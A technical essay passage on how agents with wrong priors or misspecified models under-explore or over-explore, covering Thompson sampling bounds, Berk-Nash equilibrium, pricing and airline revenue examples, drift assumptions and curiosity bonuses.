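In the proof, the square comes from multiplying a probability by a loss, both of which have bounds proportional to H. In each round, the wrong prior changes the agent's choice with a probability of at most 2ε on average, so the probability that it changes any choice over H rounds is at most 2Hε. Such a change can reduce the total reward by up to HB.

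For rewards between 0 and 1 and an error ε of 0.001, the agent loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 10 in a task of 10 rounds, and at most 20 out of 100 in a task of 100 rounds. At 500 rounds, the bound equals the maximum total reward, so it is uninformative for tasks of that length or longer. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the loss must grow with the square of the number of rounds, H. When there are far more arms than rounds and ε is far below 1/H, some pairs of priors produce a loss of about H²ε/2, a quarter of the upper bound.

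The bound holds only if a small change in the agent's posterior produces a small change in the probabilities of its actions. Thompson sampling meets this condition. An agent that compares the value of information with its cost does not, because near break-even a tiny change can switch it from trying an option to ignoring it. The theorem also covers a version of the knowledge gradient that estimates values by random sampling, but the bound grows with the number of samples. With two arms and 100 samples at each of its two stages, the bound is 40,600 times as large, so it is uninformative even for an error of 0.001.

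An agent that plans exactly has a simpler guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1, changing the prior by ε changes any fixed policy's expected total reward over H rounds by at most εH. The expected total reward of the best policy under the wrong prior is therefore at most 2εH below that of the best policy under the true prior, or 2ε per round for a task of any length.

According to the abstract, performance "degrades gracefully with misspecification". This can be true even of an agent that never tries the better option, because the guarantee averages over tasks. Suppose each task lasts 10,000 rounds and a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky arm gives a reward of 1 in every round in one task out of 1,000, and nothing in the other tasks. The agent's prior probability that a risky arm is good is only one in 100,000, so the prior is off by about 0.001.

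With the correct prior, the agent would try the risky arm once in every task. This usually loses 0.5, but in one task in a thousand it gains 5,000, for an average gain of about 4.5 per task. With the wrong prior, the agent expects a try to gain only 0.05 on average and to lose 0.5, so it never tries. This reduces its average reward over all tasks by less than 0.1 per cent, but in every task with a good risky arm, it loses half of what it could have earned.

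A good average result across worlds doesn't guarantee a good result in the one world an agent lives in. For that agent, the true prior puts all its probability on that world, so an agent that gave it a probability of 0.01 has an error of 0.99. A bound proportional to the error is then too loose to be useful.

Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian agent needs only a "grain of truth", meaning a tiny prior probability on the real environment, because Bayesian algorithms should converge to the best policy if the horizon is long enough. This holds for Thompson sampling in Liu and Li's problem, but not for AIXI with a dogmatic prior. AIXI never explores under that prior, even though the prior gives every computable environment some probability.

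### Priors learned from past tasks

If small errors in the prior matter in long tasks, the agent needs an accurate prior, which it can estimate from earlier tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues show how to do this for two common families of priors. The number of tasks needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε², so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many tasks. They ran a simulation with six arms and ten rounds per task. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, an agent that estimated both the arms' average rewards and the correlations between them performed almost as well as an agent given the correct prior. An agent that estimated only the averages and assumed the arms were uncorrelated levelled off at a much lower reward.

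Neural networks can learn a prior without anyone writing it down. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, train a network on past tasks to predict each outcome of an action from the earlier ones and from information such as a news headline. To choose an action, the agent uses the network to generate all the outcomes it has not seen, one at a time, feeding each back in as if it were real. It then picks the action with the best average across observed and generated outcomes. If the network's predictions are right, this is exactly Thompson sampling.

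Their bound on the average loss per round, for A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, has two parts:

√(A ln A / 2T) + √(A × excess loss / 2).

The *excess loss* measures, in nats, how much worse the network predicts a whole sequence of outcomes for one action than the true process would. Only the first part shrinks as T grows. With ten actions and an excess loss of 0.01 nats, the second part is 0.22 a round and exceeds the first after about 230 rounds. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to problems in which the best action depends on the user, and finds a similar penalty that does not shrink with T.

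Cai and colleagues give an example in which the loss per round is constant, which does not follow from an upper bound alone. Safe arms succeed half the time, and with some fixed probability there is also a risky arm that succeeds three-quarters of the time. The agent's prior makes good risky arms so improbable that the agent almost certainly plays only safe arms for all T rounds. Whenever a good risky arm exists, the agent loses about a quarter of a unit of reward per round.

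Thompson sampling will probably never try an arm whose prior probability of being best is 1/T², where T is the number of rounds in the task. In a task of 500 rounds, the chance of trying the arm is 1 in 250,000 each round, or about 1 in 500 over the whole task. This prior shrinks as the task gets longer. If it stayed at 1 in 250,000 and the agent played for millions of rounds, the agent would eventually try the arm and learn its value.

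Cai and colleagues use this point to explain an apparent conflict in the literature. The classical guarantees for Thompson sampling apply to one fixed problem as the number of rounds grows, so the data eventually overcome the prior. The worst-case results use a new problem for each horizon, and in the hardest ones the prior gives the truth less and less probability as the horizon grows. They add that Liu and Li's formula gives a regret of T² if p is 1/T³. But total regret can't exceed T when rewards are between 0 and 1, so the formula is uninformative there.

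The same neglect of unpromising actions is often useful. A news site with 1,000 new articles and 500 visitors can't show every article once, so it has to rule out most of them based on their headlines. Under Thompson sampling, an action with less than a 1/T chance of being best gets less than one try on average over a task of T rounds. Cai and colleagues prove that if the prior is correct, the main part of the regret then depends on the number of actions that remain plausible rather than the total number. A wider prior would protect the agent against mistakes, but the site would also show bad articles to more visitors.

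The learned priors did well in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. On simulated tasks, a flexible network had nearly the same regret as Thompson sampling with the true prior. The method also worked in a semi-realistic news task with about 11,000 articles, where a small language model processed the headlines. Networks with lower prediction loss also had lower regret. These results concern averages over new tasks of the same kind as the training tasks, so they don't show how the method performs on rare or unfamiliar tasks.

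A low average prediction loss can hide the error that stops exploration. In the earlier example, one risky arm in 1,000 was good, but the agent's prior probability was one in 100,000. This mistake adds at most 0.0036 nats to the expected loss on a sequence of outcomes. Predicting 500 fair coin flips gives a loss of about 347 nats, roughly 100,000 times as much. A developer who looked only at average loss would probably miss the error, even though it keeps the agent away from every good risky arm.

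### Do language-model agents under-explore for this reason?

When a language model chooses actions, what it learned in training could also act as a bad prior. Cai and colleagues cite studies by Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), Nie and colleagues (2025), and Harris and Slivkins (2025) as evidence that language models have trouble exploring in bandit problems, though a bad prior is only one possible cause of this trouble.

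An agent can also fail to explore because it uses its predictions badly. Cai and colleagues compare a fair coin with a coin that always lands on the same unknown side. The chance of heads on the next toss is one half in both cases, but a test toss is useful only for the second coin, because it reveals how that coin will always land. An agent that looks only at its prediction for the next outcome can't tell the two situations apart, even if that prediction is perfect.

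In 2025 experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave four agents the same trained network and tasks with ten actions and 500 rounds. One agent generated all the missing outcomes before choosing. The other three relied on the network's prediction for the next reward. One of these always took the action with the highest prediction, one did so 90 per cent of the time and otherwise chose at random, and one chose at random with higher probabilities for actions with higher predictions. All three had higher regret than the agent that generated the missing outcomes. Since every agent used the same network, a worse learned prior can't explain the difference.

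If a language-model agent settles on an option early, that is therefore weak evidence that its implicit prior is wrong. To show that the prior is the cause, an experiment would have to keep the agent's way of choosing fixed and change only its initial expectations, for instance by telling it how often unpromising options turn out to be good. The experiments of Cai, Zhang and their colleagues used networks trained for the task, with a language model only to read headlines, so they do not establish why general-purpose language models explore too little.

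## How can an agent keep collecting data and still settle on the wrong action?

An agent with a bad prior may never try the better option, but one with a wrong model can keep collecting data forever, even about every option, and still settle on a worse one. The agent's actions determine which data it sees. If the data from an action favour the model in which that action is best, each round makes the agent more confident in its mistake.

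### Two models that are each right about one arm

Suppose two arms give average rewards of 1 and 2, with noise of variance 1. The agent considers two models. Under model V, the average rewards are 1 and 0, so arm 1 is better. Under model G, they are 0 and 2, so arm 2 is better. Each model is wrong about one arm but has the correct average reward for the arm it ranks higher.

With this noise, a model's KL divergence from the truth on an arm is half the square of its error about that arm's average. On arm 1, V has no error and G is off by 1, so each pull moves the log-odds towards V by 0.5 nats on average. On arm 2, G has no error and V is off by 2, so each pull moves the log-odds towards G by 2 nats on average. Arm 2 is four times as informative per pull, but the agent gets that evidence only by pulling arm 2.

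Suppose the agent starts at even odds and happens to pull arm 1 thirty times. The log-odds in favour of V rise to about 15, which leaves G a probability of about 1 in 3.3 million. Perfect information is then worth 0.0000006 a round to the agent, or 0.6 over a million remaining rounds. The agent expects a single pull of arm 2 to lose it 1, so it has no reason to try. It loses 1 a round for ever, while V correctly predicts both the average and the spread of everything it sees. One forced pull of arm 2 would not help much, because the agent would need about seven to change its mind.

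A greedy agent pulls arm 1 whenever it gives V a probability above two-thirds, because it then expects more from that arm. Suppose it starts at 90 per cent, so the odds against V are 1 to 9. As long as it pulls only arm 1, these odds stay the same on average, because V is right about that arm. The agent won't try arm 2 unless they rise 4.5-fold, to 1 to 2, and the chance that they ever do is at most 1 in 4.5. At least 78 per cent of such agents therefore never try the better arm.

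### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Economists call beliefs like these self-confirming. Fudenberg and Levine introduced the concept of *self-confirming equilibrium* in 1993. In such an equilibrium, an agent takes the best action given its beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything that action lets it observe. Its beliefs about actions it doesn't take may be wrong. Choosing arm 1 while believing in V meets this definition, and so does choosing arm 2 while believing in G.

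Many agents have models that are wrong even about what they observe. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) covers these agents by replacing the requirement that beliefs be correct with a weaker one. In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, the agent acts optimally given its belief, and its belief puts all its probability on whichever of its models best fit the data its actions generate. Unlike a passive learner, the agent affects which models fit best through its actions, and those actions depend on which models it believes.

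Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. But an agent that optimises exactly may be unable to reach some of these equilibria. Esponda and Pouzo can prove convergence to any given equilibrium only for agents that ignore the future and whose mistakes die out over time.

One of their examples is an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the instructor's words have no effect. But the instructor believes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of the praise or criticism, which ignores regression to the mean. The instructor wants a good second performance but incurs a penalty for insincerity, which grows with the distance between the first performance and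 the average.

Suppose this cost is 1.8 times the distance. In equilibrium, the instructor then criticises every performance below about 1, which is 84 per cent of them, although only half are below average. The next performance averages 0 after either criticism or praise. Since criticised performances average −0.3 and praised ones average 1.5, criticism seems to add 0.3 and praise seems to take away 1.5. Criticism therefore appears better than praise by 1.8, which just offsets the cost of insincerely criticising a performance of 1.

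This instructor never stops using both praise and criticism, so the mistake comes from how the instructor chooses between them, not from too little experience with either. If a coin toss decided whom to praise, neither praise nor criticism would appear to have any effect.

### Which equilibria can last

A model may have several Berk-Nash equilibria, but an agent can't necessarily settle on all of them. If several models are equally close to the data from an action, Berk-Nash equilibrium requires only that the action be best under some mixture of them. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that an agent can settle on an action only if it meets a stricter condition, which they call *uniform* Berk-Nash equilibrium. For each of the closest models, the action must be best under some belief confined to models that predict the same results for that action as that model does.

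The agent abandons an action whenever it becomes nearly certain of a model that recommends a different one. As with the fair coin, this eventually happens with each of the equally close models, at different times. In the paper's example, customers' values for a product are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the seller thinks the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half of the customers buy. The lower range predicts 37.5 per cent and the higher range 62.5 per cent, so the two models are equally wrong. The best price is 4 under the lower range and 5 under the higher one, so the seller never settles on 5.

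Their second theorem concerns an action that is strictly the best one under every belief confined to that action's closest models. Once the agent's belief is near enough to those models, the agent will very probably take that action for ever, however much it cares about the future. Arm 1 meets this condition in the example above because V is its only closest model, so an agent that is sure enough of V will very probably keep choosing arm 1. The theorem itself assumes a finite set of possible outcomes.

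In some problems, an agent can settle on the wrong action whatever its prior. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a seller who chooses to produce 1 or 2 units while a competitor watches and responds. The competitor produces 2 units two-thirds of the time if the seller produces 1, but only one-third of the time if the seller produces 2. On average, the seller therefore earns 2.33 by producing 2 units and 1.83 by producing 1. The seller wrongly believes that the competitor can't see its choice. When producing 1 unit, it expects the competitor to keep producing 2 units two-thirds of the time even if the seller switches to 2, and calculates that switching would earn only 1.67.

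As long as the seller's prior doesn't rule out part of its list of models, each output has a positive chance of becoming permanent. The seller also sees no reason to experiment, because it believes it would learn the same things about the competitor from either output.

### Thompson sampling with two wrong models

Thompson sampling always recovers eventually in Liu and Li's problem, where one of the two hypotheses is true. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) work out what happens when both may be false.

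Suppose V recommends arm 1, G recommends arm 2, and the agent gives V a probability of p. It then pulls arm 1 with probability p, and the log-odds in favour of V change in the next round by an average of

pΔ₁ + (1 − p)Δ₂,

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the average changes from one pull of each arm. A positive value means that the data from that arm favour V. In the example above, Δ₁ is 0.5 and Δ₂ is −2, so the average change is zero when p is 0.8. Above 0.8, the evidence tends to push the agent further towards V, and below 0.8 towards G.

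The signs of Δ₁ and Δ₂ determine what happens in the long run. In the table, the gap is the difference between the two arms' true averages.

| Regime | Evidence | Beliefs in the long run | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | Each model fits better on the arm it recommends | Certainty in one model, with chance deciding which | Zero or the whole gap |
| Uniform dominance | One model fits better on both arms | Certainty in that model | Zero if it recommends the better arm, otherwise the whole gap |
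| Self-defeating | Each model fits worse on the arm it recommends | No certainty | The gap times the share of rounds spent on the worse arm |

If both models recommend the same arm, the agent simply pulls it for ever, whether or not it is the better one.

The example with V and G is self-confirming, so the agent becomes certain of one of them, and the chance that it ends up with V depends on its starting belief. An appendix to the paper mistakenly gives the formula for the balance point as the formula for this chance. That formula gives 80 per cent for any starting belief, which contradicts the paper's theorem.

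Uniform dominance can lead an agent to settle on the wrong arm. Dai and colleagues list its regret as zero in the two-arm case, but only because they assume that the better-fitting model recommends the better arm. Suppose the arms' rewards are again 1 and 2. One model predicts 1.6 and 1.5, and the other predicts 3 and 4. The first is much closer on both arms, so the agent becomes certain of it, even though it ranks the arms in the wrong order and the second model ranks them correctly.

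In the self-defeating regime, acting on either model produces evidence against it. In one of the paper's simulations, one model predicts that the two arms pay 1 and −1 on average, and the other predicts −1 and 1. The true averages are −0.2 and −0.6, so whichever arm the agent chooses pays less than it expected. In the long run, the evidence for the two models has to balance, which here means the agent pulls the better arm 75 per cent of the time, for an average regret of 0.1 a round. Esponda and colleagues found earlier that the share of time spent on each action can settle even when the agent never settles on one action, although in some of their examples the shares don't settle either.

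The regime depends on the models and the true process, while the agent's decision rule affects how often it pulls each arm. Extra exploration can help, but the agent may need a lot of it. Suppose the agent in the V and G example takes the arm that looks best 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one at random. Once it favours V, it still pulls arm 2 in 5 per cent of rounds. The rewards from those pulls favour G, but those from the other 95 per cent favour V, so the log-odds still move towards V by 0.375 a round on average. The agent can therefore pull arm 2 thousands of times, see an average reward of 2, and still become certain of a model that predicts an average of 0. To break the lock-in, it would have to choose at random in more than 40 per cent of rounds.

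### Prices and airline seats

Dai and colleagues apply their classification to a shop that learns about demand while it sets prices. The shop considers two possible levels of overall demand and misjudges how sharply sales fall as the price rises. If it overestimates customers' sensitivity to price, it always settles on one price. If it underestimates this sensitivity, it may switch between prices forever.

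Suppose true sales are 7.5 minus the price, plus noise, but the shop believes that each unit of price reduces sales by two. It considers two models. The first predicts sales of 12 at a price of zero, which makes 3 the best price, and the second predicts 8, which makes 2 the best price. At a price of 3, the shop sells 4.5 units on average, which is closer to the first model's prediction of 6 than to the second's prediction of 2. At a price of 2, it sells 5.5 on average, which is closer to the second model's prediction of 4 than to the first's prediction of 8. Sales at each price therefore favor the model under which that price is best. The shop earns an average of 13.5 a period if it settles on 3 but only 11 if it settles on 2. At either price, the favored model's prediction is off by 1.5 units on average, so the shop's data contain signs of the error, unlike the data of the agent that believes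 V.

The paper suggests that a firm can identify its regime by calculating which model the evidence would favour at each price. That calculation requires the true demand at both prices, which the firm doesn't know. Once the firm settles on one price, it stops collecting data about the other.

Airlines can lose revenue through a similar loop. In *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (2006), Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt analysed airlines that use past full-fare sales to decide how many seats to reserve for full-fare customers. Some people who would pay the full fare buy a discount ticket if one is available. An airline that overlooks this mistakes the lost full-fare sales for low demand, so it reserves fewer seats on the next flight. More people who would have paid the full fare then buy discount tickets, and full-fare sales fall again.

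Suppose 120 people want to fly on a plane with 100 seats, and they book in random order. Half of them would pay 300 if necessary, and the rest would pay only 100. The airline starts by holding back 60 seats, the number of people willing to pay the full fare. The first 40 people to book all buy discount tickets. Of the remaining 80, about 40 pay the full fare, so the airline concludes that full-fare demand is 40 and holds back 40 seats next time. It then sells 30 full-fare tickets, then 25, and the number eventually settles at 20.

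At that point, the airline forecasts 20 full-fare sales and makes 20. Its revenue has fallen from 16,000 to 14,000 per flight, although it could earn 18,000 by offering no discounts. The airline uses its last sales figure as its forecast, so it is not Bayesian, but it still ends up with a self-confirming belief.

### Longer lists of models

With more than two models, Dai and colleagues track the log-odds of each model against one reference model. Each model's recommended action shifts these log-odds by a certain amount and direction on average. The overall expected shift is the average of these shifts, weighted by the agent's current probabilities. If no weighting makes the shifts cancel out, the agent will eventually eliminate at least one model. If some weighting does, the agent may keep switching among all the models, or its probabilities may still move away from that weighting until it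 eliminates some. After any elimination, the same analysis applies to the remaining models. The agent can end up with one model or keep switching among a small group.

Balance among all the models becomes rare as the list grows. If the directions are random and symmetric, the probability that m models have a balance point is 2^(1−m), which is one half for two models and 1 in 512 for ten. The directions of real models are not random and symmetric, and the paper's conditions for the different outcomes are sufficient but not necessary. Still, this suggests that an agent with many wrong models will usually discard most of them.

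Giving the agent more candidate models doesn't ensure that a good one survives. The agent can settle on any model that is self-confirming, meaning that it fits the data from its own recommended action better than the other models do. Suppose each model recommends a different action, and chance determines which model best fits the data from each action. With ten models, each has a one in ten chance of being self-confirming, so there is one such model on average. With a hundred models, the average is still one. In this example, self-confirming models are no more likely than the others to recommend good actions.

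### Assuming slightly too little noise

An agent can also neglect the better arm for a very long time when its only error is underestimating the noise. Many bandit algorithms have regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds when their model is right. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime*, note that algorithms optimised for this slow growth are highly sensitive to even slight misspecification over long horizons. Their paper *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* shows that regret can grow as a power of the number of rounds under such misspecification.

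A rough calculation for Thompson sampling shows where the power comes from. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise that the agent assumes and σ₀ the true one. Suppose the first reward from the better arm happens to fall short of the other arm's average by an amount d. In each later round, the agent tries the better arm again with a probability of roughly exp(−d²/2σ²). If d is about σ√(2 ln T), this probability is 1/T, so the agent may well ignore the better arm for all T rounds. The true probability of such a bad first reward is roughly exp(−d²/2σ₀²), which equals T^(−σ²/σ₀²). The loss is then about T times the gap, so these unlucky runs add to the average regret an amount that grows like

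T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²),

apart from factors that change more slowly.

The exponent is zero if the agent assumes the right amount of noise, 0.19 if it assumes 90 per cent of the true standard deviation, and 0.75 if it assumes half. Playing a thousand times as many rounds multiplies this part of the regret by about 3.7 when the exponent is 0.19 and by about 178 when it is 0.75. The exponent is always below 1, so the average loss per round still falls towards zero. Unlike the agent that locks on to V, this one eventually returns to the better arm.

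The damage from misspecification also takes time to appear. Fan and Glynn show that while the agent is just beginning to tell the arms apart, regret changes only gradually with the degree of misspecification. If the arms' averages differ by 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, this period lasts roughly 10,000 rounds. A short trial could therefore make an algorithm look more robust than it would be over a longer run.

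### An optimiser that never finds the optimum

A similar failure can occur without noise, when an agent searches for the lowest point of an unknown function, such as the cost of running a machine at different settings. A common prior is a *Gaussian process*, which treats the function's values at any set of points as jointly normal, with similar values at nearby points. Its parameters describe how far the function tends to vary from its average and how quickly it changes between points.

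Many optimisers then measure the untested point with the highest *expected improvement*. This is the amount by which the point's value would beat the best one found so far, or zero if it would not, averaged over the agent's beliefs. It is also the value of information for an agent that looks one measurement ahead.

*Convergence Rates of Efficient Global Optimization Algorithms* (Bull, 2011) shows that with fixed parameters, this method finds the minimum of every function in a class that the prior determines. But users usually estimate the parameters from the measurements as they go. Bull proved that with standard estimators, the method may then never find the minimum, even for well-behaved functions in the same class.

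The problem comes from the estimate of how much the function varies around its average. The square of the standard estimate is a measure of the data's roughness divided by the number of measurements, n. For a fixed, well-behaved function, this roughness is bounded, so the estimated spread shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The agent therefore becomes more certain about regions it has never visited simply because it has taken many measurements elsewhere.

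Suppose that after n measurements the agent expects a point in an unvisited region to be 0.5 worse than the best value so far, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. By the formula for the two-option problem, the expected improvement at that point is 0.042 after 4 measurements and 0.000000005 after 100. Expected improvement falls much more slowly near the best point found so far, so the agent keeps measuring there, even though the true minimum may lie in the region it ignores. Bull also proposed estimators that prevent the standard deviation from shrinking in this way, and proved that the method finds the minimum when it uses them.

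## When does the value of information never fall to zero?

An agent can also explore for too long because the value it assigns to information stays high, or keeps recovering, even though more data will not improve its decisions. This can happen when evidence accumulates against whichever model the agent acts on, when the agent assumes that a constant world is changing, or when it treats noise as learnable. Each of these errors resembles a case in which an agent is right to keep exploring.

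### A seller that never makes up its mind

Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, gives a well-known example of a seller who keeps switching between two prices. As Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) explain in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, the seller assumes customers are equally sensitive to price at every price, when they are actually insensitive at low prices and sensitive at high ones. At the low price, customers hardly react, so the seller concludes they are insensitive and switches to the high price. There they react strongly, so the seller concludes they are sensitive and switches back. This is the self-defeating regime of the previous section, in which acting on either belief produces evidence against it.

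Nyarko's seller has two prices and cares only about present profit. Fudenberg and colleagues study a seller that also values information and has a third price that provides no information. The low, middle and high prices are coded as −1, 0 and 1. The seller considers two models of its average profit at price a, a high-price model, −a(a − 2), and a low-price model, −a(a + 2). The true average is −a² − 0.3.

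| Price | High-price model | Low-price model | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

The seller observes its profit continuously, with noise of standard deviation σ over one unit of time. At price 1, the true average profit is 2.3 away from the high-price model's prediction and 1.7 away from the low-price model's, so the log-odds move towards the low-price model by an average of 1.2/σ² per unit of time. At price −1, they move towards the high-price model at the same rate. If the seller is fairly sure of either model, it charges the price at which that model predicts worse than the other, so the evidence pushes its belief back towards the middle. At price 0, both models are wrong by the same amount and the belief does not move.

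When the seller considers the two models equally likely, it expects a profit of −1 at either outer price and 0 at the middle price. A seller that cares only about present profit charges the middle price whenever it gives each model a probability above a quarter. It then learns nothing more, so it keeps charging that price.

A patient seller weighs that loss against the benefit of finding out which model is right, since each model promises a profit of 1 at its best price. Let r be the rate at which the seller discounts future profit. From the solution that Fudenberg and colleagues derive, the expected average profit from experimenting, starting at even odds, is

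2/√(1 + rσ²/2) − 1.

This exceeds the middle price's expected profit of 0 if r is below 6/σ². Above this critical rate, the seller eventually charges the middle price permanently. Its belief stops changing wherever it enters the range in which the seller prefers that price, although the paper gives the limit as one half. Below the critical rate, the seller never charges the middle price, and neither its prices nor its beliefs settle. If time is measured in years, the critical rate is 600 per cent a year when σ is 1, so any ordinary firm counts as patient, but 6 per cent when σ is 10.

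Patience keeps the seller from ever settling on a price here, because it could settle only on the middle price, and a sufficiently patient seller keeps experimenting instead. If one of the two models were true, patience would help the seller learn, as it normally does. A sufficiently patient seller would eventually settle on the best price, while an impatient one could get stuck at the middle. The critical rate doesn't depend on the true profit function, because the seller calculates the value of information from its two models. Under both models, enough data will reveal a price that earns 1.

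With σ at 1 and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the seller at even odds expects to earn an average of 0.95 a year by experimenting. It loses 1.3 a year at either of the prices it uses, and would lose 0.3 at the middle price, which it avoids. The impatient seller does better, but partly by luck, because its decision does not depend on the true profit at the middle price.

The patient seller's value of information rises and falls. In the long run, the seller is more than 99 per cent sure of one model about half the time, and perfect information is then worth less than 0.04 a year. Someone who checked on a random day could easily conclude that the seller had finished learning. But the evidence always brings the seller back to even odds, where perfect information is worth 1. The long-run average is about 0.28.

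Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that under uniform dominance, where one model fits better at every price, the seller's beliefs converge at any discount rate. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove convergence in a class of problems with continuous actions, where a single number summarises the agent's beliefs. In *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, Li and Oikonomou (2024) study agents that care only about the present. They prove that when such an agent has two actions, the share of time it spends on each always settles, under mild conditions on its models. They also give an example with three actions in which the shares never settle.

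An agent can cycle between actions even if its hypotheses include the true effect of every action. *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags* (Li and Pei, 2020) describes an agent that is wrong about when effects appear. In the paper's example, each outcome depends on the previous round's action, but the agent attributes it to the current one. The error does no harm while the agent repeats the same action. After a switch, the agent sees the old action's typical outcome and attributes it to the new action. That combination has a probability close to zero under the true hypothesis, so the hypothesis loses most of its posterior probability.

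The agent's two false hypotheses make vaguer predictions and remain plausible after the switch. The best action under each one produces results that favour the other hypothesis, so the agent soon switches again, and its belief in the true hypothesis never recovers. For some priors, this agent takes the worse action in close to half of all rounds. Li and Pei prove that in other problems of this kind, the share of rounds in which the agent takes the best action can be arbitrarily close to zero.

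### A constant world that the agent expects to change

The seller's value of information recovers because the seller sees conflicting evidence. Even without conflicting evidence, the value of information can stay above zero if an agent assumes that what it has learned goes out of date.

Many agents allow for change by assuming that the quantity they are estimating takes a small random step every round. The standard method of updating is then the *Kalman filter*. Suppose the agent's posterior variance after the latest observation is P. Before the next one, the agent adds the assumed variance of the step, q, because the quantity may have moved. It then combines the result with the new observation, whose noise has variance R. Inverse variances add up, so the new posterior variance P′ satisfies

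1/P′ = 1/(P + q) + 1/R.

If q is zero, the variance falls towards zero as data accumulate. Otherwise, it falls only until each observation removes as much uncertainty as the next step adds. Setting P′ equal to P gives P² + qP − qR = 0, and therefore

P = [√(q² + 4qR) − q]/2.

With R = 1 and q = 0.01, the posterior variance P is 0.095, so the posterior standard deviation never falls below about 0.31.

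Suppose the world is constant but the agent assumes it drifts, and the agent correctly estimates that a risky option yields 0.3 more than a safe one. Under the assumed drift, the agent values perfect information at about 0.027 per round forever. An agent that assumed a constant world would value it at 0.00004 after 99 observations and at almost nothing after a thousand. The table shows how the floor depends on the assumed drift.

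| Assumed drift variance per round | Lowest standard deviation | Equivalent number of observations | Value of perfect information per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no limit | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.00004 |
| 0.001 | 0.18 | 32 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 11 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 4 | 0.091 |

The third column shows how many observations of a constant quantity would leave the agent equally certain. This number is capped because the agent assumes the quantity drifts. Some of the remedies in the next section cap it on purpose.

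When uncertainty is at its floor for q = 0.01, one more noisy observation is worth only about 0.00004 for the next choice, so an agent that has to pay for data may stop collecting it. Its uncertainty then grows. After 100 rounds without data, the standard deviation is 1.05 and a single observation is worth about 0.18, more than 4,000 times as much. This value keeps rising until the agent collects data again, so it eventually exceeds any fixed cost per observation and the agent resumes.

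The assumption also makes the agent's estimates worse. If the agent sees the risky option's payoff every round, each new payoff gets a weight of 9.5 per cent in its estimate, and the weights of older payoffs shrink by the same percentage. In the constant world, the estimate varies around the true lead of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the agent prefers the worse option in about 9 per cent of rounds. A plain average of 1,000 payoffs would have a typical error of 0.03.

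Continued testing is correct when the world does drift, because the better option may change. Assuming drift also helps prevent an agent from stopping exploration too early. The agent in the first section that gave up the risky arm after one bad payoff would eventually try it again if it thought the payoff might have changed. A designer who is unsure whether the world drifts must therefore choose between running tests that may be unnecessary and risking a permanent mistake.

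### Noise that the agent tries to learn

In some systems, the agent receives a bonus for exploring on top of the reward for its task. The bonus is often equal to the agent's prediction error, so that the agent goes where its model is poor. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested such a bonus in 54 environments, mostly video games. Agents trained on this bonus alone often achieved good scores.

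They also designed an experiment to show its main weakness. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last, agents without the bonus never found the goal, while agents with it usually learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal after long training. This is the *noisy-TV problem*, and it follows from a simple identity. If surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what it sees, then under the agent's own beliefs

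expected surprise = expected entropy of the noise + expected information gain.

Suppose an agent watches a coin that it knows to be fair. Its expected surprise is 0.69 nats at every flip, but its expected information gain is zero. If the agent instead starts with no idea of the coin's bias, its expected information gain from the first flip is 0.19 nats. After 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected gain has fallen to about 0.005 nats, and after 1,000 to about 0.0005, while the expected surprise is still 0.69. A surprise bonus therefore never stops rewarding the agent for watching the coin, whereas an information bonus fades as the agent learns the coin's bias.

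A surprise bonus can fail even if the agent's model is perfect. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagine a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent must commit itself at the outset either to inspecting the machine or to playing with it. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm is ever going to ring, but a display then goes dark for good. If it plays, the display stays on and shows random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows, but the agent learns nothing in advance about the alarm. An agent that maximises discounted surprise always chooses play, however little it discounts the future. Viteri and colleagues also find flaws in some bonuses based on information gain, but they prove that total undiscounted information gain rewards every strict improvement in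 the evidence collected, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and the prior excludes none of them.

Information gain fades only if the model allows for noise. Suppose a television shows one of two pictures at random every second. One agent models this as noise. Another has no noise term and assumes that the television is playing a fixed recording of unknown content, with both pictures equally likely at each point. Both agents give every picture a probability of one half, so watching can't show which model is right. The first agent gains no information, while the second gains 0.69 nats a second forever because it counts each picture as a new fact about the recording.

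This mistake also affects the value of information for a task. If the second agent can bet on the next picture, winning or losing 1, it values perfect information about the recording at 1 per bet. This value stays the same however long the agent watches, because nothing it can observe will reveal the next picture in advance.

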